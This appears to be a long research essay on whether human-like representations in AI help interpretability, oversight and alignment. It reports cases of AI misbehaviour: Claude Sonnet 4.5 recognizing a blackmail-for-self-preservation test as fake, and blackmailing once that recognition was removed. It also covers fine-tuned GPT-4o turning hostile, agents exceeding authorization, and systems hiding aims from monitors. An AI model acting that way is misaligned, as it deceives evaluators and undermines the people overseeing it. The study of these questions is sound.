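In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such a swap made the answer that fit the new concept the model's top answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

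Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the global workspace, a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialized brain processes run outside awareness, and a shared workspace with limited capacity makes a small part of their information available to all of them. The patterns play a similar role in the models, which can report them, call them up on instruction, and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning. Different tasks can also use the same pattern. For example, swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences, and they note that the models lack the recurrent loops through which the brain is thought to share information.

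Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say they had several exchanges with one of the study's authors and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review than to an independent replication.

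The finding weakens the case for using brain data to make models readable, because the workspace was already present in a model that had only learned to predict text, before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Human-likeness may still matter, since the model may have picked up human concepts from its training text, which came largely from people. The study also didn't compare more human-like models with less human-like ones. The lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary, so its readouts had to consist of words. It is more informative that changing the patterns behind those words changed the model's reasoning.

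Reading these patterns has already revealed that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in one test partly because it recognized the test, which its behaviour alone did not show. In the test scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

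### What the readable part leaves out

The readable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, but deliberate reasoning depends heavily on them. The researchers split the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", into a readable part and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part.

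Routine processing does not always depend on the readable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" there. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, although a character count appeared in the lens only when a question required it.

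Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour might also become automatic enough to bypass the readable part, so they don't claim that monitoring that part is enough for safety. The lens is also limited to single words or fragments, so "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) shows up as two separate entries. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they fail to recognize.

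### Translating instead of matching

If tools can translate a model's features into human terms, the model's own concepts may not need to resemble ours. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes one such tool, CLIP-Dissect, which labels each neuron in a vision model with the best match from a large list of concepts. A longer list can include concepts that people had not thought to look for. Other tools describe a language model's internal states in whole sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words can't. Gurnee and colleagues caution that these tools need much more computation than the lens and may produce descriptions that don't reflect the model's state.

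Translation works best for concepts that only lack a name. Any description of the loan system's feature that people could follow would leave out most of what determines its value. A translator trained on descriptions that people find convincing may also learn to produce the ones people would expect, as the human simulator does. Developers can catch this when they have another way to check the answer, but in the vault example, where the camera is rigged, they don't.

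Human-like representations might be useful even with good translation tools, because they would leave less to translate. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a language model to match people's similarity judgments, train a second to use fewer components at a time, and leave a third unchanged. They could then measure how well people using the same translation tool predict what each model does next.

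## Do human-like systems fail in ways people can predict?

People can often predict what someone will do next without knowing anything about her brain, by assuming that she finds the same things easy and hard as they do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that the more alike two agents' representations are, the better each can predict the other's actions. If so, people should be able to predict a human-like AI's failures. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's case studies concern other benefits, such as robustness, so evidence that human-like AI fails predictably must come from other work.

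A system might fail rarely, fail on the same items as people, or fail where people expect it to, and it can do one of these without the others. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. A system that also answers 10 cents shares their error, but people who make this mistake think the problem is easy, so they wouldn't expect the system to get it wrong.

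People can also predict errors they wouldn't make themselves. A program that reads addresses on parcels might fail whenever the ink is green. Postal clerks can read green ink, but they would soon learn to sort those parcels by hand.

### Measuring shared errors

Two systems that are usually right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency corrects for this. It measures how far two systems err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

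κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two systems that are each right 90% of the time, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of items, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

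Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures had conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. On these, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, led the Brain-Score benchmark when it was tested. Its high score had not made its errors more like people's. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

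Networks trained on richer data later matched people's errors better, though Qian and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the networks' accuracy was closer to people's. In tests for *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of pictures unlike those in the models' training data, error consistency between current vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

People also differ from one another in the errors they make. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with ten people, error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A system could therefore fail where people typically do and still surprise a particular user.

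Error consistency (κ) becomes hard to interpret when one system is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and a system 99% of the time, and the person also fails on every item the system gets wrong. They agree on 91% of items and chance agreement is 89.2%, so κ is only 0.17, even though their errors overlap as much as the two accuracies allow. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its error consistency with people must approach 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses one remedy, which is to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values possible at the two accuracies.

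### Where language models fail

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many of the same problems are hard for both. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people and models both reasoned worse when problems were abstract or conflicted with prior expectations. Their errors differed more on the Wason task, a harder logic puzzle.

Even when people and models tend to find the same problems hard, people can mispredict which ones a model will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested people and language models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles where all three judgments were correct and 17.8% of those where all three were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, so a prediction that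 it would fail one of them would usually have been incorrect.

That kind of mistake leads people to use a system too little. Failures on tasks that look easy are more dangerous. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on questions that people find easy. But the larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions better, still had no range of easy questions on which users could count on them not to err.

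The link between human and machine difficulty may also depend on the task. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well language models mark students' short answers, models did not reliably do worse on questions where human markers disagreed. A school that sent only those questions to a teacher might miss many of the model's mistakes.

### Predicting failures from successes

People usually judge a system by a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe these judgments with a human generalization function, which gives how likely a person thinks a system is to answer one question correctly after she has seen its answer to another.

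They illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first can do all arithmetic but nothing else. The second can do all arithmetic and also multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly judges that the first can only do arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. She sees the second do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the single-variable third wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more. Her inference would have been sound for a person, since people learn single-variable calculus first.

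To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other.

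The changes that did occur followed a pattern. The researchers trained a version of BERT on the judgments. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It predicted that wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change someone's mind.

The researchers used BERT to predict people's expectations and tested how well these fit eight language models. Their score gave more weight to misplaced confidence when mistakes mattered more. Of the eight models, GPT-4 fit expectations best (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but worst (0.379) for users who required 99%. People who saw a capable model answer well became too confident about its other answers.

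The differences in the second result are small, with all eight scores at the 99% threshold between 0.379 and 0.392. The test also used predicted rather than actual human beliefs, each based on a single answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may fit people's expectations better or worse.

In Vafa and colleagues' study, Llama-2 70B worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on a nearly identical problem. A system whose abilities went together as a person's do would surprise people less often in this way. But the study didn't compare the models' representations with people's, so it doesn't show that human-like representations would make a model's abilities go together in that human-like way.

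*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of AI tools that succeed on one request and fail on a similar one. Such a tool can be very good on average and still hard to use well, because users can't tell where it is reliable.

People don't easily learn a system's weaknesses from experience. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that did well or badly in one area to do the same in others, even after seeing evidence that it didn't. Teaching people about a system's failures helps only sometimes. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), users who were told about a language model's typical failures became better at anticipating its failures in 10 subjects and worse in 4.

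### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A serious drawback of human-like failures is that human overseers tend to miss errors they would have made themselves, including errors from biases they share with the system.

Suppose a system and a human checker each judge whether contracts are safe to sign, and each is wrong about 10% of them. The checker notices an error when she disagrees with the system. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of contracts, so she catches nine in ten of the system's errors.

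Now suppose that their error consistency is 0.5. As calculated above, they agree on 91% of contracts and disagree on 9%. Since they err equally often, the system is the one in error on half of the disagreements, or 4.5% of contracts. It is wrong on 10% altogether, so both are wrong on the remaining 5.5%. In general, when both err 10% of the time, the share on which both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09κ:

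| Error consistency (κ) | Contracts on which both are wrong | Share of the system's errors that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A less accurate checker can therefore be safer if her errors are independent of the system's. Such a checker who was wrong on 30% of contracts would miss 30% of the system's errors, while the more accurate checker, whose error consistency with the system is 0.5, would miss 55%. But the less accurate checker would also wrongly object to 27% of contracts, compared with 4.5% for the more accurate one, which could make her too expensive to use.

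The calculation assumes yes-or-no judgments. When there are many possible answers, the checker and the system may both be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement can still prompt a second look. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts such a case as agreement. Error consistency can also understate the danger. In the earlier example of a 99% accurate system, the person would catch none of the system's errors, even though κ is only 0.17.

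### How well people catch AI errors

Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured complementarity on 3,957 items, many typical of safety work, such as deciding whether a model is being deceptive or an AI agent's plan is unsafe.

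Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%, so people and the model tended to miss the same items. But on 12.7% of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%.

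Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly based on how confident each was, but none worked reliably. On average, the best rule in each set-up did 0.3 percentage points worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

With help from the AI, people's errors also became more like the AI's. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their accuracy on the items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy barely changed, so measuring only overall accuracy would have hidden the drop. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the drop.

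*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found less room for people to improve on the AI's answers. People were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and model answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Shared errors do further harm when people don't allow for them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's agreement with her as independent confirmation. If she and the AI rely on much the same information, she counts that information twice and becomes too confident. This could easily happen when someone trusts an AI because its reasoning resembles hers.

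### AI checkers share errors too

Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, but AI systems often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

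Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

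Independence matters even when both checks are done by AI. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested whether models could find the right point to click on a screen. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time caught 4 of its 23 errors, while asking a different model caught 14.

Human checkers are valuable partly because their errors differ from an AI's more than another AI's errors do. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. Training that makes an AI's errors more human-like, as Dapello and colleagues' training on monkey recordings did for pictures, could reduce this advantage, and prompting may not easily restore it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to correct for human errors or to reason differently from people when making forecasts. The correlation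 between human and AI errors changed from positive to negative in only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

### When predictability is worth the cost

Whether people should prefer predictable or independent errors depends mainly on whether anyone will check the results. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. One makes human-like errors, with an error consistency of 0.5 with its checker. Its users foresee 60 of the errors because they know such cases are hard, and they send those cases to a specialist, who gets them right. The other system's errors are independent of the checker's, and users foresee none of them.

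Without a checker, the human-like system leaves 40 errors and the other system leaves 100. If a checker misses 10% of the other system's errors, 10 remain. The human-like system probably leaves more than 10, because the errors that users didn't foresee are the ones that look right to people. If the checker misses 30 of the 40, the human-like system leaves three times as many errors as the other.

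Predictability therefore matters most when people have to decide in advance whether to rely on a system and can't check it afterwards, as when a driver decides whether to let a car steer in fog. Independence matters more when someone reviews each decision before it takes effect, especially if a single missed error could do great harm, as when a reviewer looks for hidden sabotage in an AI's code.

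People can predict errors that they wouldn't make themselves, as the postal clerks did with green ink, so developers may not always have to choose between a system whose errors people can predict and one that doesn't share people's mistakes. A system could also share people's sense of which cases are hard without sharing the mistakes they make confidently. Researchers could test for this by asking people to answer a set of questions, say how sure they are, and predict which ones the system will get wrong. The most worrying errors are those that nobody predicted, on questions where people confidently gave the same wrong answer as the system.

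## Why shared concepts do not settle what a system wants

The errors in those examples are honest mistakes about a contract or a picture, but a system can also do harm without misjudging anything. A scammer who phones pensioners and poses as their bank has to know whom they trust, what frightens them and how to stop them from calling a relative first, and he takes more money the better he understands these things.

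Critics of representational alignment argue that an AI system could have people's exact concept of harm and use it to cause harm. Two systems can also sort every situation into the same categories and rank those situations in opposite orders of preference.

Wynn and colleagues accept part of this when they call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. The dispute is over how much such representations help if a system's concepts do not constrain its aims.

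### The same similarities, the opposite goal

The formula that Wynn and colleagues use to explain the benefit of shared representations also shows its limit. Their learner's prediction is a weighted sum of the known ratings:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here the y's are those ratings, and the w's are weights that come only from the table of similarities. If every rating changes sign, so does each term, and therefore the prediction. The table doesn't depend on the ratings, so it stays the same, and a learner whose table correlated perfectly with the person's still has a perfect correlation.

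In the earlier example, a learner that shared a person's sense of similarity used her ratings of two thefts to predict how she would rate taking a neighbour's parcel. With the same table of similarities, other ratings give other predictions:

| Source of the ratings | Friend's wallet | Sweets from the shop | Prediction for the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | −2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Someone who wants thefts | +2 | +1 | +1.2 |
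| Someone who is indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rival of the shopkeeper | −2 | +4 | +0.8 |

All four learners match the person's similarity judgments perfectly, and only the first would leave the parcel alone.

Human-like concepts even make the reversed learner more dangerous. A learner that treats the parcel as only slightly similar to the thefts would predict +0.4 from the reversed ratings, so it would favor taking the parcel less strongly. A learner that wrongly treats the parcel as the opposite of a theft would predict −0.4 and leave it where it was.

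A similarity table can't record which end of a scale is the good one. This is a problem for the argument that people's concepts already contain their values. On that argument, a system with the concept of cruelty would have to represent cruelty as bad, because calling an act cruel normally condemns it. But suppose, for example, that returning a lost wallet has a moral score of 2, asking for directions 0 and stealing −2. The differences between these scores are 2, 2 and 4. Reversing the scores to −2, 0 and 2 leaves every difference unchanged, so both sets of scores produce the same table. This applies even to Wynn and colleagues' simulations, which computed the table from moral scores alone.

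Brain scores have the same limitation. Suppose a voxel's activity is three times the harm an act does, and a model stores harmlessness, which is harm with the sign reversed. The linear map gives the model's number a weight of −3 and predicts the voxel perfectly.

The proof covers only a learner whose similarity table stays fixed, but most neural networks change their representations as they learn from rewards. A network rewarded for stealing parcels might learn to make finer distinctions between doorbells and door locks than most people do, and its similarity table would then partly reflect its goal. The formula proves that perfect representational alignment is compatible with any set of ratings, but experiments are needed to find out how often networks share people's concepts but not their goals in practice.

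### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Research on psychopathy offers a rough test of whether having human concepts guarantees concern for others. Psychologists use the term for a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Some people with these traits commit serious crimes. If they understand right and wrong as other people do, then even a human brain with human concepts doesn't guarantee that concern.

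In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) argue that psychopaths understand right and wrong. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, along with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas. In some, he could save several people by an impersonal act, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley towards one person. In others, he could save them only by harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

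All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopathic offenders also gave similar answers to the others about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Their emotional responses, however, differed. In a stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders.

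The study is too small to be strong evidence. With groups of 14 and 35, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopathic offenders were more willing to accept direct harm in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where it would benefit other people, and in four of those the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues report that these differences were not significant, but a study this small would probably find that even if the differences were real.

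Their question, "Would you X?", is also a problem because it is about what a person would do, not whether it is right. Other researchers have found that the answers differ. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several, but no more likely to judge the sacrifice acceptable. A later review, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, cites two studies with this pattern. The answers about promises and stealing are therefore better evidence than the answers to the dilemmas for the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong.

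*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people, and its results support the same conclusion, with qualifications. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem, and at 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. A study the size of Cima and colleagues' would detect an effect that small only about one time in six.

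Even these weak correlations may overstate any failure to understand morality. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of unusual moral judgment, although many philosophers defend that choice. Published studies also showed a stronger link (0.18) than unpublished ones (0.03).

In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people treat as relevant when judging an act. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). In the formula, this looks like a difference in the ratings, not in the table. These people seem to know that an act is harmful but give the harm less weight.

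### Evidence that understanding is impaired too

Some researchers doubt that psychopaths' moral understanding is intact. Much of the disagreement concerns a task in which people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a waiter for no reason would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it, whereas wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only because of a custom. In early studies by the psychologist James Blair, adult psychopaths tended to treat the two kinds of act as equally forbidden. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring representational alignment, because it measures which wrongs people group together.

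Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts by whether they were morally wrong (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012). They told the prisoners that exactly half the acts were wrong, so that no one could try to look reformed by calling everything wrong. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at sorting, but those with higher scores for emotional traits, such as a lack of remorse, did worse.

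The philosophical paper *Psychopaths and blame* offers an explanation. The prisoners' task was easier because they were told how many acts belonged in each category, and intelligence accounted for 54% of the differences in their answers. An intelligent person can learn how others use the word "moral" without sharing the reactions behind it. They would sort familiar cases correctly but might get unfamiliar ones wrong, with no one else's usage to follow.

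*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a related weakness in the standard dilemmas. These dilemmas test abstract principles, such as whether one may kill one person to save five, and people can answer them by reasoning about words. When the researchers separated judgments about causing physical harm from judgments about causing emotional distress, they found that psychopathy did affect people's moral judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy affects both a person's own standards and their understanding of other people's.

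The title of Cima and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong. Psychopathic people understand most moral distinctions, and their understanding seems to differ from other people's much less than their behaviour does. But some may have a different concept of emotional harm. If people learn that concept partly by being upset at others' distress, concern and understanding are not fully separate in humans, and a system that really shared the concept might be more likely to share the concern.

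That hope transfers poorly to AI. A language model learns how people use moral words from an enormous amount of text, and *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent psychopaths learn the same way. The model doesn't need to feel distress at anyone's suffering to understand those words. The unfamiliar cases would be the right test for a model, but passing them would show only that it had the concept.

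### Where the brain's goals might come from

If concepts don't supply motives, something else in the brain must. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed what that might be. Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote Mineault and colleagues' roadmap, explains and defends the proposal in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience, much as a neural network does in training. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends the reward signals that the rest of the brain learns from. Evolution fixed most of its rules, which make food, warmth, play and company rewarding and pain unpleasant.

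On this theory, humans learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because different signals train similar learning machinery. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of revisions to Byrnes's online series, illustrates this with MuZero, a program that learns to play games from rewards. If its reward were always 0, it would make random moves forever and never start to fight for justice. This corresponds to the third row of the parcel table, where a learner with perfect concepts and ratings of 0 has no preferences.

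The theory has to explain how fixed instincts can respond to things that evolution never met. A scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but nothing in her hypothalamus represents colleagues. Byrnes suggests that the brain has circuits, which he calls thought assessors, that link the two subsystems. Laughter shows how they might work:

1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but no real threat, as in tickling.
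2. A thought assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict when the innate circuit will fire.
3. The assessor strengthens its connections to the neurons that help it predict and weakens the others.
4. As the child learns more abstract concepts, such as an awkward remark at dinner, the assessor comes to respond to some of them as it once did to tickling.

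By the same process, an innate reaction to another person's face or voice might become attached to learned concepts such as friendship. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different innate signal.

If he is right, researchers who train AI on brain recordings have mostly copied the wrong part of the brain for this purpose. The visual, language and premotor regions used in the experiments on robustness, speech and robot movements are all in the cortex. They would contain the concepts that motives act on, but the signals that turn those concepts into motives would come from elsewhere.

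Marblestone divides AI research into architectures (how a system is built), learning rules (how it changes in response to errors) and training signals (what counts as an error or a success). He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two and barely explored the third. In his view, neuroscience can now help AI most by explaining how the brain trains itself.

### How much of this is conjecture

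The evidence for the broad division is stronger than the evidence for its details. Researchers have found cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and the search for company after isolation. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if most of the brain's specific evolved instructions were there.

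Songbirds offer some evidence that innate rewards can draw on learned content. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons, which signal reward, respond to whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the brain suppresses this response. The reward must therefore depend on both a memory and the social setting. This doesn't show that the bird has thought assessors, let alone that people acquire compassion through them.

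Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated, and he thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years. The theory also rests on a disputed claim, that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes, who makes this claim, reports that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject it because they think evolution built specialized concepts into the cortex. If they are right, some human motives might depend on structure in the cortex after all.

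The theory's relevance to AI depends on another conjecture. Byrnes expects that future AI with general intelligence will work as he thinks the brain does, learning continually from a reward function that programmers write. He says nobody yet knows what function would make such a system care whether people live or die. He doesn't think today's language models work this way, since they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. Marblestone concedes that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory won't be very relevant to AI safety.

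### Changing a model's aims without teaching it new concepts

Language models provide evidence that training can alter what a system does much more than what it knows. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

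The code examples didn't discuss slavery or people's welfare, so the model must have drawn on concepts it already had. In one control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security lesson. The code had the same flaws, but the model didn't become hostile on other topics. The model apparently generalized from the malice implied by hiding the flaws, and it must have had some grasp of the difference between betraying a user and helping a teacher.

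This is close to what the formula predicts. A person would also group sabotaging someone's software with giving him dangerous advice. Training the model to do one made it more likely to do the other, so a human-like grouping of bad acts seems to have spread bad behaviour from one subject to another. The experiment isn't a clear case of reversed ratings, though, because the model's similarity table may also have changed. Betley and colleagues didn't compare the table before and after the training. Most of the model's answers also remained harmless.

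In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents had sometimes gone beyond what their developers authorized. An agent may do this because it misunderstands the limits, or because it understands them and pursues its task anyway. Human-like concepts would help only with the misunderstanding.

### Shared concepts make a goal cheaper to specify

Proponents can accept all of this and still argue that shared concepts make the right goal easier to learn. If a person divides 1,000 situations into 20 kinds and feels the same about every situation within a kind, a system that shares her division needs 20 ratings to learn what she wants. A system that treats every situation as unrelated may need all 1,000, and one that divides them differently may confidently get many of them wrong.

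A complete reversal is also easy to spot in a system with human-like concepts. Such a system applies its ratings consistently, so its attitude to stealing from a friend's wallet shows its attitude to stealing the parcel. A system with strange concepts might leave wallets alone but steal parcels, without showing this in any test that people thought to run.

This reply is right that shared concepts help a system learn what people want. Developers can't reward a system for protecting patients' consent unless something in the system corresponds to consent, and the reporter that Christiano and colleagues want to train also depends on such a correspondence. But shared concepts make it easier to teach any goal that people's concepts can express, so twenty ratings from a fraudster would teach the system to commit fraud just as easily.

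The argument about spotting a reversal also assumes that a system shows its aims when people test it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in the blackmail scenario partly because it recognized that it was being tested. A system that understands people's concepts well also understands what its testers hope to see. If a system hides its aims, shared concepts might therefore make behavioural tests less informative, although they could still make its internal states easier to read.

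Indifference is harder to detect than reversal. The shopping assistant orders the right coffee every day until a manufacturer offers it a commission. Checking even a few hundred of its choices would not distinguish it from an assistant that cared about Alice, unless one of those choices involved a commission.

### Passing behaviour on through representations

Some researchers think a system's behaviour depends more on its representations than the objection allows. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) try to pass desirable behaviour from a teacher model to a student model by giving the student the teacher's pattern of similarities. They hypothesise that properties such as robustness and fairness lie in the structure of a model's representations.

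The student trains on its own task and minimizes a combined error:

α × (error on the task) + (1 − α) × (1 − CKA)

CKA is centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Dapello and colleagues used with monkeys. The number α sets the weight of the student's own task. The teacher receives no labels or human judgments at this stage. It only processes the student's pictures so that the student's table can be compared with its own.

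In the main experiments, the teachers had learned to recognize objects in corrupted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, while the students trained only on clean pictures with more categories. Pogoncheff and Beyeler then tested the students on kinds of corruption that neither the teachers nor the students had trained on. When teachers that knew 10 categories guided students learning 100, the students' accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average. That was 32.6% of what they would have gained by training on corrupted pictures, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. The method worked even for a student 25 times as large as its teacher. Students improved less when they copied the teacher's activity directly than when they copied its similarities.

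This is good evidence that similarity structure can carry robustness. It says little about motives, because recognizing a blurred cat is a matter of perception. Pogoncheff and Beyeler mention honesty as an example of aligned behaviour, but leave it to future work. They did test language models, where the student learned from the teacher's answers with or without the added similarity target. The table shows what share of the possible improvement the student achieved:

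| Questions | Student | Answers alone | Answers and similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | medium | 7.8% | 16.1% |
| Science | large | 17.7% | 24.2% |
| Common sense | medium | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| Common sense | large | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Neither method helped on a third set, which consisted of yes-or-no questions. These tests measured knowledge and understanding, so they don't show whether a disposition can be transferred through a similarity table.

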